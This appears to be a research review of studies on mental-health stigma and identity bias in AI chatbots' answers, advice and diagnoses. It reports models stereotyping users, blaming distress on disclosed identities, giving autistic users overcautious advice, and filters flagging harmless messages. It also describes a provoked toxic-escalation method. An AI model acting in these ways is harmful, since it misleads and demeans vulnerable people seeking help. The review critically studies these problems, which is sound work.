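GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 75%. For alcohol dependence, the rates were 43% and 79%. All of the five models except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, showed significantly more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. All five always answered "not willing" when asked about a person with alcohol dependence marrying into the family. Llama 3.1 405B almost always rated violence as likely when the person had symptoms of schizophrenia. No model showed stigma towards people with daily troubles.

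Larger models did not reliably show less stigma. Llama 3.1 405B showed less stigma overall than the 8B version but more than the 70B version, although both larger models did better than the 8B on depression. Newer models had no clear advantage either. GPT-4o showed less stigma than Llama 3.1 405B and 8B, but not significantly less than Llama 2 70B. The comparison with Llama 2 is weak because it was the only model that didn't answer the multiple-choice questions properly.

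The models gave these answers even though their instructions summarised clinical guidelines for therapists, including the rule not to stigmatise. When Moore and colleagues removed the instructions, the models showed as much stigma or more, with one exception. Professional boundaries, such as not socialising with clients, are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the refusals.

The models in this experiment were general-purpose models, although Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *Exploring the Dangers of AI in Mental Health Care*, describes them as therapy chatbots. The commercial therapy bots appeared only in a separate test of replies to users with symptoms.

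*Assessing GPT's Bias Towards Stigmatized Social Groups* (2025) includes GPT-4o's response to a question about renting a room to an American with symptomatic schizophrenia. GPT-4o chose "probably unwilling" and explained its choice by referring to "renting a room in my home", unpredictable behaviour and the safety of the household. GPT-4o has no home, so it was probably writing what a cautious homeowner might write. The same reasoning could still cause harm if the model gave it as advice to a user who asked whether to accept a lodger with schizophrenia.

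*Bias in Large Language Models for Mental Health* is a larger vignette study but provides weaker evidence about stigma. It asked nine models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Llama, ten social questions about people with different symptoms. It then measured bias by how much the models' answers differed from human experts' answers, using automated measures of text similarity. The answers differed in wording and meaning, and the size of the difference depended on the symptom and its severity. But a low similarity score doesn't show that an answer is stigmatising, because two equally accepting answers may share very few words. Opposite answers can also share nearly all their words, as in "I would be comfortable working with him" and "I would not be comfortable working with him".

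### Stigma in written reasoning

Developers train models to avoid openly offensive statements, but stigma "often does not appear in such a direct form", as Xi Wang, a PhD student in cognitive science, says in a report by SafetyNews New Zealand. One place to look for it is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*. They work for BetterHelp, which funded the study. BetterHelp sells online therapy, so it would benefit commercially from evidence that chatbots make poor therapists. It has published the data and code, so others can check the results.

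The team added vignettes about borderline personality disorder, eating disorders, bipolar disorder and psychosis, and tested eight models. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then chose an answer. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the tested models, marked stigmatising passages using categories that clinicians had helped develop, and rated their severity from 1 (none) to 5 (overt).

In one example, a model answered that it would be willing to have Mary, who had symptoms of depression, marry into the family because her condition was treatable. The final answer counts as free of stigma, but the reasoning is still stigmatising because it implies that a person with an untreatable condition would be unacceptable.

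All the models showed more stigma in their reasoning than in their final answers. The more capable Claude models showed less stigma in their final answers but not in their reasoning. Telling a model to act as an expert therapist generally reduced stigma in the final answers but increased it in the reasoning. Even the reasoning about people with daily troubles often contained stigma by this measure, mostly because the models treated ordinary difficulties as symptoms of illness.

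These rates depend heavily on the severity threshold the researchers chose. A single passage with a severity of 2, or "low stigma", was enough for the reasoning to count as stigmatising. When they required at least 3, most models still showed a gap between reasoning and final answers, but the Llama models had similar rates on both. Two clinical experts agreed well on severity, but the published agreement figure covers only 49 of the 100 passages they rated. It excludes passages with an average severity below 2, so it is weak evidence that experts can separate low stigma from none.

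The finding about daily troubles is also weakened by a question that asked how likely the person was to have a mental illness, which invites an "expert therapist" to look for symptoms. Claude Opus 4.5 received 18 stigma tags for this vignette, compared with 40 to 58 for other models, but it may have tagged its own writing leniently.

A chatbot's users may never see its reasoning, and the reasoning doesn't always show what determined the answer. The study is better evidence that these models can still produce stigmatising ideas than that users read them.

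### Prompts in English and Chinese

The language of a prompt can also change a model's answers. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B matched English and Chinese versions of several stigma questionnaires. Chinese prompts produced higher scores on most of them. The table shows results for three of the questionnaires. The first two are scored from 1 to 5, and the depression questionnaire is scored from 1 to 6.

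| Questionnaire | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shame about seeking therapy | 2.33 | 2.86 | 2.20 | 2.41 |
| Health workers' attitudes to patients | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.56 |
| Depression: what most people believe | 2.21 | 2.73 | 3.00 | 3.14 |
| Depression: the respondent's own view | 1.33 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 2.44 |

Xu and Hu link the pattern to research that finds more stigma about mental illness in East Asian societies. If the models have learned this difference from text, their higher scores on questions about what most people believe may accurately describe those societies. That could explain much of GPT-4o's shift on the depression questionnaire, but not Qwen3's, which was larger on questions about the respondent's own view.

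The statistical tests probably make the differences look more certain than they are. The researchers asked each question 100 times at a setting that minimises random variation, so many of the answers were probably near-copies. On a questionnaire about mental illness in general, GPT-4o's scores of 4.39 in English and 4.44 in Chinese differed significantly by this method. When the researchers allowed more variation, the English score was slightly higher.

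The two models also judged whether conversations about a person with mental health difficulties contained stigma. GPT-4o detected 46.6% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese, while Qwen3 detected 54.7% and 44.1%. Both models underestimated the severity of depression in social media posts more often in Chinese than in English. They could therefore be more likely to miss stigma and underestimate illness when a user writes in Chinese, though the study used translated texts and only two models.

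### Requests for hostile text

*Navigating the Rabbit Hole* (2025) deliberately provokes models. The researchers start with a statement that members of a group, such as a nationality or religion, are nice or not nice people. They ask the model to make the statement more toxic, then repeat the request with each new version.

In *Navigating the Rabbit Hole*, models prompted for increasingly toxic text often attacked people with mental illnesses, even when the first statement didn't mention them. The paper maps how the attacks moved from one group to another, and reports that mental health groups were easier to reach than other groups and came up more often. In one passage, the open model Mistral described all people with mental illnesses as dangerous and called for their punishment. Few people who want advice would ask for increasingly toxic text, so the experiment can't show how often such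 statements appear in normal use. It does suggest that the models associate mental illness with danger and blame, and that some prompts can bring this out.

In *Auditing LLM Responses to Harmful Stereotypes Targeting Mental Health Groups*, Dutta, Magu and colleagues (2026) asked open models to justify stereotypes about people with mental illnesses, as a user might. Several widely used models endorsed the stereotypes. The results varied between model families, versions and illnesses, and common moderation tools often missed the discriminatory answers. Because the request presupposes that the stereotype is true, some of these answers may reflect compliance with the request more than the model's own associations.

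### Stigmatising words in clinical notes

A model can also pick up stigma from the text it receives. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral clinical notes and replaced some phrases with stigmatising ones. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". The notes contained up to 21 such phrases, which expressed doubt about the patient or blamed or disparaged them. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same.

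Nine models then chose between treatment options. All of them tended to recommend less intensive care after reading the stigmatising notes, and even one stigmatising sentence shifted their choices significantly. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender or race. Phrases that cast doubt on symptoms changed the recommendations most.

Some of this shift may be reasonable, because the paired phrases don't always mean the same thing. A doctor might treat a patient who shows "poor effort" on a movement test differently from one whose movement is "limited by discomfort." The researchers also scored more comprehensive treatment as better, which isn't always true in medicine. Still, changing "still has" to "is insisting" adds little evidence about the patient's pain.

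The patients had sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. None of the cases was psychiatric, and Huang and colleagues list psychiatric disorders among the conditions that still need testing. A model would probably also react to a note describing a patient with depression as "noncompliant", but this experiment didn't test that.

The study does have the advantage of testing newer models. Six of the nine date from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sankar and colleagues repeated the vignette survey on models up to Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, while the comparison of English and Chinese used only GPT-4o and Qwen3. The high stigma rates that Moore and colleagues found may therefore be a poor guide to the chatbots people use now.

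### From survey answers to advice

A model's survey answers about John may not predict how it behaves in a conversation. It might say it is unwilling to have him as a neighbour, but still respond kindly and sensibly when he writes that he can't sleep. It could also give survey answers that show no stigma, then help his landlord draft a polite letter turning him down.

Fong, Jiang and colleagues come closest to testing this in *SDARE-Bench* (September 2026). They had AI models write 1,138 messages from single users and 1,388 group conversations, with and without stigma, each ending in a request for help. The messages cover 93 kinds of stigma, only some of which concern mental illness. Eight models tried to identify the stigma and wrote ordinary replies. A classifier trained on experts' judgments then checked whether each reply expressed stigma.

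The result for single users depended mostly on who was asking.

| User's role in the message | Replies that expressed stigma |
|---|---|
| Stigmatises someone else | 69.0% |
| Supports someone else's stigma | 63.5% |
| Belongs to the stigmatised group and accepts the stigma | 25.0% |
| Belongs to the stigmatised group | 12.8% |

The last two rows matter most for people seeking help. The 12.8% rate is much lower than the survey results might suggest, but it is still about one reply in eight. The classifier's labels differed from the experts' on 8.6% of replies, which could affect a figure this low. But across all eight models, it flagged only 11 replies to single-user messages without stigma, so it doesn't seem to flag replies indiscriminately.

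People who think badly of themselves because of their mental illness may be at greater risk, and for them it matters most whether the chatbot agrees. Such self-stigma is fairly common in what people write. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) found stigma in 87 of 470 texts. Of these, 24 contained self-stigma, while only seven described people with mental illness as dangerous. Survey questions about neighbours and violence would miss much of this stigma.

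The models in SDARE-Bench were open ones such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral. The 12.8% is an average over all 93 kinds of stigma, so users with schizophrenia might fare better or worse than it suggests. In group conversations, stigma appeared in 69% of replies, and this rose to 97.5% when one participant expressed stigma and the other three supported it. These group results matter more for a chatbot in a family or workplace chat than for private advice.

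The content of a test's questions seems to affect how much stigma it finds at least as much as their format does. Fong and colleagues argue that fixed-choice tests underestimate stigma, because an older test with the answers "yes", "no" and "can't tell" found it 2.37% of the time, compared with 31% for single users in SDARE-Bench with the same models. But Moore and colleagues found rates of 38% and 75% using fixed-choice questions.

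Several studies measured attitudes and behaviour in the same models, and the two often came apart:

- Moore and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave about half as many stigmatising survey answers as Llama 3.1 405B, but that the two responded inappropriately to users with serious symptoms at about the same rate.
- In the study by Xu and Hu, switching to Chinese raised GPT-4o's score for shame about therapy more than Qwen3's, but reduced Qwen3's ability to detect stigma more than GPT-4o's.
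- Huang and colleagues also asked models how much they liked and respected each patient. Stigmatising notes lowered Gemini's attitude scores most, but changed the treatment decisions of Qwen and DeepSeek most.
- Fong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly judged whether stigma was present in 89% of single-user messages and Qwen3-8B in only 49%. Yet their own replies expressed stigma at similar rates, 31% and 33%.

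These comparisons involve few models, and an inappropriate reply to a user with delusions isn't necessarily stigmatising. But the comparisons are still a good reason not to rank chatbots for psychological advice by their survey answers. None of these studies ran a more direct test, which would give a model the vignette about John, then a message from John himself, and check whether models whose survey answers reject him also give him worse advice.

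## Does the support a user gets change with the identity they disclose?

Chatbots' replies change when a user discloses an identity. In a large recent test, models recognised suicide risk and offered crisis lines about equally often whatever identity the user named, but some models explained the user's distress differently depending on that identity. Other studies find differences in what models encourage people to do. These studies tested only finished models, so the cause of the differences is unknown.

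### Empathy towards Black and Asian posters

In an early study, *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) looked for differences in empathy in GPT-4's replies to posts from mental health forums on Reddit. They trained classifiers to rate how strongly each reply expressed warmth, showed an understanding of the person's feelings, and explored those feelings further. Each rating was absent, weak or strong, and the overall score was the average of the three.

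Few posters state their race, so the team had GPT-4 guess it from the text. One clue was a mention of knotless braids, a hairstyle associated with Black culture. A researcher who checked 100 posts agreed with 94% of the guesses about race. The test used 253 posts by people who seemed to be Black, 58 by people who seemed Asian, 47 by people who seemed White, and 520 with no clue to the poster's race.

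GPT-4's replies to Black posters scored 2% to 15% lower for empathy than its replies to White posters or posters of unknown race, depending on the instructions and the comparison. Its replies to Asian posters scored 5% to 17% lower. Race alone may not explain these gaps, because the groups wrote different posts. Black posters received about 17 replies each from other Reddit users and White posters about six, which suggests their posts came from different forums or covered different topics. The human replies to Black posters also scored about 11% lower than those to White posters.

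Gabriel and colleagues also ran a controlled test that avoided this problem, and they found much smaller differences. They took 11 posts that gave no clue to race and wrote eight versions of each. Some versions stated the poster's race and gender, as in "I am a 32yo Black woman", and others only hinted at them, for example by mentioning natural hair. GPT-4's average empathy scores for these versions ranged from 0.47 to 0.55, compared with 0.53 for the original posts. Eleven posts are too few to rule out a small effect, but the result gives little reason to think race itself made GPT-4 less empathetic.

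Telling GPT-4 to take race, gender and age into account removed the significant gaps in its replies to the real posts. The same instruction did not work reliably for GPT-3.5 or for a model trained on mental health data.

### How models explain a user's distress

Goel and colleagues ran a much larger audit of newer models, adding sentences such as "I'm gay" to posts about distress. They found little difference in basic safety between marginalised and majority identities. Refusal rates differed by at most 2 percentage points in all but one comparison, and rates of referral to crisis services were nearly identical. Recognition of suicide risk varied far more by model than by identity. Phi-4-mini recognised the risk in about half of its answers and Gemini-3.8-Flash in at least 96%, but within each model the rates for the two kinds of identity differed by less than 2 points.

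Goel and colleagues measured refusals, crisis referrals and risky content, while the earlier study measured empathy. The two sets of results therefore don't show that models have become fairer since GPT-4, which Goel and colleagues suggest as a possibility.

The models differed more in how often they attributed distress to the user's identity. When the user named a marginalised identity, Gemini-3.8-Flash suggested that it was a cause of the distress in 4.6% of answers to the suicidal Reddit posts and 8.7% of answers to the second collection, which concerned self-harm. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 4.8% and 8.9%. The rates for majority identities were between 0.2% and 0.5%. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and MedGemma showed smaller differences in the same direction. Phi-4-mini almost never attributed distress to an identity, but it also missed half of the suicide risk, so its low rate does not make it a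 good example of support.

In one post, the writer was recovering from surgery and worried about rent and their relationship. When the post began "I'm White", the model's reply listed the surgery, depression, financial worries and relationship difficulties. When it began "I'm an immigrant", the model wrote almost the same sentence but replaced the financial worries with "your immigration status", which the writer had not mentioned.

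Immigrants were affected most. The table gives the percentages for all six models together. The "distress" column covers 153 Reddit posts about loneliness or lack of love, none of which contained suicidal content.

| Identity added to the post | Identity blamed, suicidal posts | Identity blamed, distress posts | Identity-specific help offered, suicidal posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 5.1% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
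| Trans | 3.5% | 8.6% | 19.0% |
| Disabled | 1.4% | 7.0% | 0.7% |
| Black | 2.1% | 6.6% | 8.3% |
| Gay | 1.6% | 4.5% | 18.9% |
| Bisexual | 0.9% | 4.1% | 15.1% |
| Latino | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Lesbian | 1.2% | 2.6% | 18.2% |
| Muslim | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.7% |
| Straight, cisgender, White or Christian | 0.1–0.3% | 0.2–0.4% | 0.1–0.4% |
| None | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Models blamed immigrants' identity most often but almost never offered them a service for immigrants. They often gave LGBTQ+ users the name of a specialist helpline, usually the Trevor Project or Trans Lifeline. This may be partly because these helplines are well known and there is no equally famous equivalent for immigrants. In replies to the distress posts, models also often blamed disabled users' identity, and they offered these users very little specialist help.

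The higher rates in the distress column matter for everyday advice, since most people who ask a chatbot about their troubles are not suicidal. Perhaps responses stay closer to a standard safety message when a user mentions suicide, and so include fewer theories about the cause.

Small differences in the table mean little. The AI judge flagged 1.7% of Gemini's answers to suicidal posts even when no identity had been added, so some flags are probably errors or come from other details in the post. One of the researchers checked 50 answers, confirmed 24 of the 25 flagged ones, and found no attribution in the 25 unflagged ones. But 25 answers are too few to rule out that the judge missed attributions in several percent of the unflagged answers, so the true rates could be noticeably higher.

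### ChatGPT and LGBTQIA+ users

In a smaller study, *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in ChatGPT itself. They gave ChatGPT 5.3 50 questions that people had sent to therapists about depression, anxiety, self-esteem and break-ups. They asked each question in its original form, with a statement that the user was straight, and with a statement that the user was, for example, gay, bisexual or transgender. They ran each version three times and counted a behaviour if it appeared in any of the three answers.

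| Behaviour | Original | Straight | LGBTQIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the user's identity | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Focused on identity needlessly | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Treated the user unfairly because of identity | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

Mentioning a user's identity is often harmless, and some users would want it. The second row is a better measure of bias. In one of the nine cases, a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh. ChatGPT suggested that many gay men are still affected by past rejection and use humour as "a social shield", though he had mentioned neither. It gave no such explanation when a straight man asked the same question.

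The figure of nine in 50 exaggerates the difference from Gemini's and Qwen's rates, because it counts a question if any of its three answers had the problem. The rate per answer was between 6%, if only one answer to each of those nine questions had the problem, and 18%, if all three did. The lower end is close to the rates that Goel and colleagues found.

ChatGPT's practical suggestions stayed broadly the same across the three versions, with one clear exception. When a lesbian mother asked how to help her daughter, who had severe depression and obsessive thoughts, ChatGPT comforted the mother and offered practical strategies only if she asked again. It had answered the original version of the question directly.

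In one of the original questions, a woman asked whether the voices in her head would ever stop. ChatGPT replied that being bisexual isn't something that needs to stop, although she had not mentioned her sexuality. Callihoo and colleagues treat this as an invented identity, but it could also be a flaw in the experiment. They used the ChatGPT app with its default settings, and the app can draw on a user's earlier chats, so the detail may have come from another test question. If it did, earlier chats could have affected other answers too.

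### Instructions written with clinicians

Goel and colleagues repeated their whole audit with different background instructions, which they had developed with a clinician on the team. The ordinary instructions simply told the model to be helpful and empathetic. The new ones told it to sort each post silently into one of three levels and respond accordingly:

- In a crisis, such as when the writer has thoughts of suicide, the model gives a short reply that expresses concern, acknowledges the distress and directs the person to emergency services, a crisis line and someone they trust. It gives no general advice and ends by asking whether they are safe.
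- If concern is elevated, for example because the writer sounds hopeless, it acknowledges what they have said, asks about their safety, and may suggest a simple way of coping.
- Otherwise it offers empathy and practical help, without raising suicide unless the post calls for it.

The rate of distress attribution for marginalised identities fell from 1.9% to 0.3% on the suicidal Reddit posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% on the second collection. The models now mentioned a crisis service in 93% to 100% of answers, and the share of answers with any risky content fell to between 1% and 5%.

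None of these instructions mentions identity. The improvement probably came from the crisis script, which limits the model to about 150 words and leaves little room to explain the user's distress. Nearly all the posts behind these figures would call for that script, so the figures don't show how well the instructions would work for less serious problems, such as being unhappy about extra shifts. The models also mentioned users' identities less often overall, even where mentioning them might have helped.

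### Insight or assumption?

Researchers disagree more about how a chatbot should respond to the link between discrimination and distress than about whether the link exists. Minority stress theory, which is well supported, holds that stigma and prejudice put extra strain on marginalised people. A user may not have connected their distress to discrimination, and a reply that does so could be a relief. If the guess is right, the user may also trust the chatbot more.

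The objection is that the chatbot replaces the user's account with a standard story about their group. Goel and colleagues call this "compassionate othering", a term from research on medical students who wrote sympathetically about refugee patients but saw them mainly as refugees. In established methods of culturally informed care, the clinician asks what the patient thinks is wrong before offering an explanation. A user who feels misunderstood may also leave the conversation, which is especially dangerous if they are suicidal and have not found other help.

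Asking the user would largely address both concerns. With a question like "Has being an immigrant made any of this harder?", ChatGPT can raise the possibility without assuming the answer. But some users will be tired of having every problem linked to their identity, and ChatGPT would presumably not ask a straight man whether being straight had made things harder.

The usual measures of empathy can't settle this question. On the scale that Gabriel and colleagues used, replies earn points for interpreting a person's feelings, so a reply that confidently blames a Black user's loneliness on racism could score higher than one that sticks to what the user wrote. A rise in measured empathy towards marginalised users might therefore partly reflect more stereotyping.

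The audit can't settle it either. The researchers added the identities themselves, so there is no fact about whether an immigrant's status was the cause, and no users judged the replies.

### Advice to autistic users

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured how six models' advice changed when a user disclosed autism, then showed some of the results to 11 autistic adults and asked for their views.

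They began with 12 documented stereotypes, such as that autistic people are introverted, dangerous or uninterested in romance. For each one, the models wrote 120 everyday dilemmas with two options, like joining colleagues for drinks or going home to rest. The team checked that each set of dilemmas was relevant by having users claim the stereotyped trait or its opposite, and the models' advice usually shifted. Then they compared the advice with and without a statement such as "I am autistic". They measured the size of the change as

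gap = |share with disclosure − share without| / the larger of the two shares

Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining a social invitation 15.5% of the time without the disclosure and 74.4% of the time with it. On average, the six models were about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining when the user made the disclosure. Most of them also became more likely to recommend sticking with familiar things, staying home instead of going on a date, and letting a conflict go, though the last effect was small. The changes were statistically significant for 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype.

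Disclosing autism and disclosing a stereotyped trait, such as being "introverted" or "obsessive", had only weakly correlated effects on the advice across dilemmas. The average correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.33 depending on the model. This suggests that the models did not simply treat "autistic" as another word for these traits. Several models seem to have become more cautious in general when a user disclosed autism.

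Some change is reasonable here, because a person who mentions autism when asking about a party probably wants the answer to take it into account. This case differs from adding "I'm an immigrant" to a post about rent. But autistic people vary widely, and a single fact about the user is a weak reason for a model to switch from usually recommending the party to usually advising against it.

The autistic participants were divided over the models' cautious advice. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, and said such advice could do real damage. Another thought the same advice made some sense. A third appreciated the caution because they did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". A fourth said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some people liked cautious advice in one situation and found it patronising in another.

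The model's reasons also affected participants' judgments. One participant saw a chart of the results and assumed the model was being condescending, but changed their mind after reading its explanation about the user's comfort. This could mean the advice was better than it looked, or that a considerate explanation makes a stereotyped recommendation easier to accept. Despite their criticisms, most participants said they would tell a chatbot about their autism if they wanted advice about other people. Several would rather describe their particular traits than just say "I am autistic".

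Eleven Americans are too few to show how common each view is, though their answers can show that reasonable people disagree about this advice. They judged examples that the researchers had chosen, not replies to their own problems. The models are no longer current, and the tests made the models choose between two options, whereas a chatbot can normally suggest a compromise, such as going to the party for an hour.

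### Family, culture and religion

Therapists and counsellors have also criticised chatbots for ignoring users' cultures. Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, followed seven trained peer counsellors for 18 months as they wrote instructions to make language models act as counsellors. The peer counsellors tested the models in 110 sessions about their own problems. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions based on transcripts of real ones. From this work, the team listed 15 ethical violations, three of which concern gender, cultural and religious bias.

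In one simulated session, a user from the Global South had broken family rules and was sad that this had hurt their mother so much. The model replied that the user's worth did not depend on what other people said or did. One of the psychologists commented that this reply had nothing to do with the user's culture, religion or values. A peer counsellor described a similar case, in which the user was worried about their role in the family but the model treated the problem as one of independence and personal boundaries.

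The other two biases involved automatic warnings. One peer counsellor found that the system often flagged messages about female abusers as breaking the rules, but not similar messages about male abusers. A message about shame over a ritual in a minority religion also set off a warning, although it broke no rule. Iftikhar and colleagues note that the gender bias could come from the platform's moderation filter rather than the model.

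The study doesn't report how often these problems occurred and included no matched messages from users of other backgrounds. The models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3 and Llama 3.2, are old. They were also instructed to use cognitive behavioural therapy, which works by questioning unhelpful thoughts. A model following those instructions might advise any user, from any country, not to take a mother's disappointment so hard.

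In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested newer models for the same tendency. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered ten dilemmas on topics such as arranged marriage, ageing parents and a family's opposition to therapy. The user wrote in English or a local language, sometimes adding a sentence such as "I am from India". Two AI judges scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (advice that puts the group first) to 5 (advice that puts the individual first). Jeripity Venkata then compared these scores with World Values Survey answers, converted to the same scale.

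On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society.

The sizes of these gaps are unreliable, because the survey questions are often about something other than the dilemma. For example, the benchmark for the dilemma about therapy is a question about religion. The conversion also put some countries at the ends of the scale. On four of the ten dilemmas, Japan's benchmark is 5, so no advice could be more individualist, while Nigeria's is 1 or 1.09, so almost any advice would be more individualist. The method therefore partly determined the results for both countries.

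The judges' scores are more informative without the survey. When users wrote in English and named their country, the average ranged from 3.05 for India to 4.40 for Germany, with Japan at 3.50. The models adapted their advice to the country, but only the advice for India scored close to the neutral 3. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the judges knew each user's country and may have applied their own stereotypes.

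Matching a country's average would not necessarily make the advice better. In the therapy dilemma, the user has had severe anxiety for almost a year, a doctor has recommended a therapist, and the user believes they need help, but their family says seeing a therapist would bring shame. A chatbot that sided with the family because the user comes from a religious country would be applying a stereotype. A good answer would support the user in getting help and take the family's fears seriously, perhaps by suggesting how to talk to the family or how to keep the visits private.

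Jeripity Venkata suggests that human feedback may contribute to the individualist advice because most raters come from English-speaking, individualist societies. The study doesn't test this, and the InstructGPT raters don't clearly fit that description, since Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups in OpenAI's survey. But those raters followed an American company's instructions, and much of the advice in English pretraining text probably stresses personal choice too.

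Culture also affects how people describe distress. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* summarises clinical research in which Chinese patients with depression reported more bodily symptoms than Canadians of European descent, who reported more psychological ones. The usual explanation is that a headache is safer to admit to where mental illness is heavily stigmatised. A chatbot that relies on words like "sad" or "hopeless" could miss depression in a user who mainly reports bodily symptoms, but assuming that every Chinese user with a headache is depressed would lead to false diagnoses.

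*CCBENCH* (2026) tests a more careful approach, in which the model has to infer cultural norms from hints in a user's health questions. Its norms for Vietnamese users include describing distress as headaches or back pain, and taking traditional remedies alongside Western medicine. These norms are also generalisations about a group, so a model should act on them only when the user's own words suggest they apply.

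## Does the diagnosis a model suggests depend on the patient's group?

The diagnosis can depend on the patient's group, at least when the symptoms fit more than one condition. The largest differences come from a study of eating disorders, in which models diagnosed depression far more often in Black and Latine (Latino or Latina) patients than in White ones. But that study's results are odd enough to raise doubts about its test cases, and several other studies have found little or no difference in diagnosis.

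### Anorexia or depression?

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,152 short case descriptions. Each begins with a header stating the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age group, income, command of English, and whether they lived in a city. For each of the 192 combinations of these details, the researchers produced a clear case of anorexia and an ambiguous case, each in three writing styles. Matched pairs of cases have identical clinical text and differ in one header detail.

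Ten models from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, gave only the most likely diagnosis for every case. In the clear cases, they diagnosed anorexia almost 100% of the time, whatever the header. In the ambiguous cases, they did so 23.6% of the time overall, and the rate varied greatly with the patient's group.

| Patients in ambiguous cases | Anorexia | Depression |
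|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |
| Asian | 46.4% | about 15% |
| Men | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Women | 17.5% | 37.4% |
| High income | 27.2% | 40.4% |
| Low income | 20.1% | 46.1% |

The 15% for Asian patients follows from the other figures. The remaining answers were other diagnoses, such as adjustment disorder or a different eating disorder.

McCalla and colleagues report the differences as odds ratios. The odds of a diagnosis are the probability of getting it divided by the probability of not getting it. For depression, the odds are 0.62 / 0.38, or 1.63, for Black patients and 0.248 / 0.752, or 0.33, for White patients. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.9. The published ratio is 6.09 because the team also adjusted for differences between the ten models and for the other details in the header. For Latine patients,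 the unadjusted ratio is 7.4 and the published ratio is 9.57.

Black patients received a depression diagnosis 62% of the time, 2.5 times the rate for White patients (24.8%). McCalla and colleagues write that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" to receive the diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio, which can make a difference sound larger than the percentages do. The difference is still very large, and it appeared in all ten models, with odds ratios from 2.69 to 11.72.

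### A poor match for clinicians' stereotypes

Clinicians tend to picture a person with anorexia as a thin, affluent White girl, and to miss the illness in men, ethnic minorities and poorer people. In line with this stereotype, the models diagnosed anorexia less often in Black, Latine and low-income patients. But they can't simply have copied clinicians' prejudices, because they diagnosed it more often in men than in women, and most often in Asian patients. They also diagnosed depression more often in men, whereas clinicians tend to overdiagnose it in women.

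The mismatch may be partly due to how the researchers grouped the answers. They counted atypical anorexia and several other eating disorders under "other", so a low anorexia rate among women doesn't prove that the models overlooked women's eating disorders. White women received no depression diagnoses in 720 answers, and fewer anorexia diagnoses than White men, so the models must usually have given them another diagnosis.

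McCalla and colleagues suggest that training may have overcorrected for gender stereotypes. Some indirect evidence supports this. For instance, women became more common in OLMo 3's stories about workers after each later stage of training.

Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, found a similar hint in GPT-4o. They gave it first-person descriptions of ADHD symptoms and asked it to match each one with "women", "men" or the irrelevant word "basketball". It generally leaned towards women, although doctors diagnose ADHD more often in men. When it chose between names such as Kristin and Shawn, its answers ranged from a nearly even split to roughly the gender proportions in a large clinical sample. One would expect this if training had made the model react to explicit gender words but not to names. However, the model was matching symptoms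 to a gender, not diagnosing a patient whose gender it knew.

Neither study compared models before and after training on human feedback, so overcorrection remains a guess. Two of the smaller models McCalla and colleagues tested also diagnosed anorexia more often in women, unlike most of the others. The team suggests that the rate was high among Asian patients because models may have learned a link between Asian identity and thinness from the internet, but they didn't test this either.

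### Ten models, one set of cases

A flaw in the test cases could explain some of the strangest results. The overall rates and odds ratios imply roughly these rates of depression diagnosis for men and women separately:

| Patients in ambiguous cases | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 0% |
| Black | 30% | 90% |
| Latine | 95% | 50% |
| Asian | 15% | 15% |

The higher rate for Black patients comes entirely from women, because the models diagnosed depression less often in Black men than in White men. No obvious stereotype would explain why ten models diagnosed depression in half of White men, no White women and nine in ten Black women with the same symptoms.

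A simpler explanation is that the symptoms varied a good deal across the ambiguous cases. Some patients seemed preoccupied with what they ate and worried about gaining weight, which suggests anorexia. Another case sounds much more like depression. A teenager had less appetite after a stressful event and his family had noticed that he was socially withdrawn, but he denied any preoccupation with food or weight.

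McCalla and colleagues state that the wording was identical within each matched pair. But in their main analysis they pooled all the ambiguous cases and didn't adjust for which description a patient had. If the depression-like descriptions went mostly to Black women and Latine men, even an unbiased model would produce a pattern like this. All ten models were given the same cases, so their agreement doesn't rule this out.

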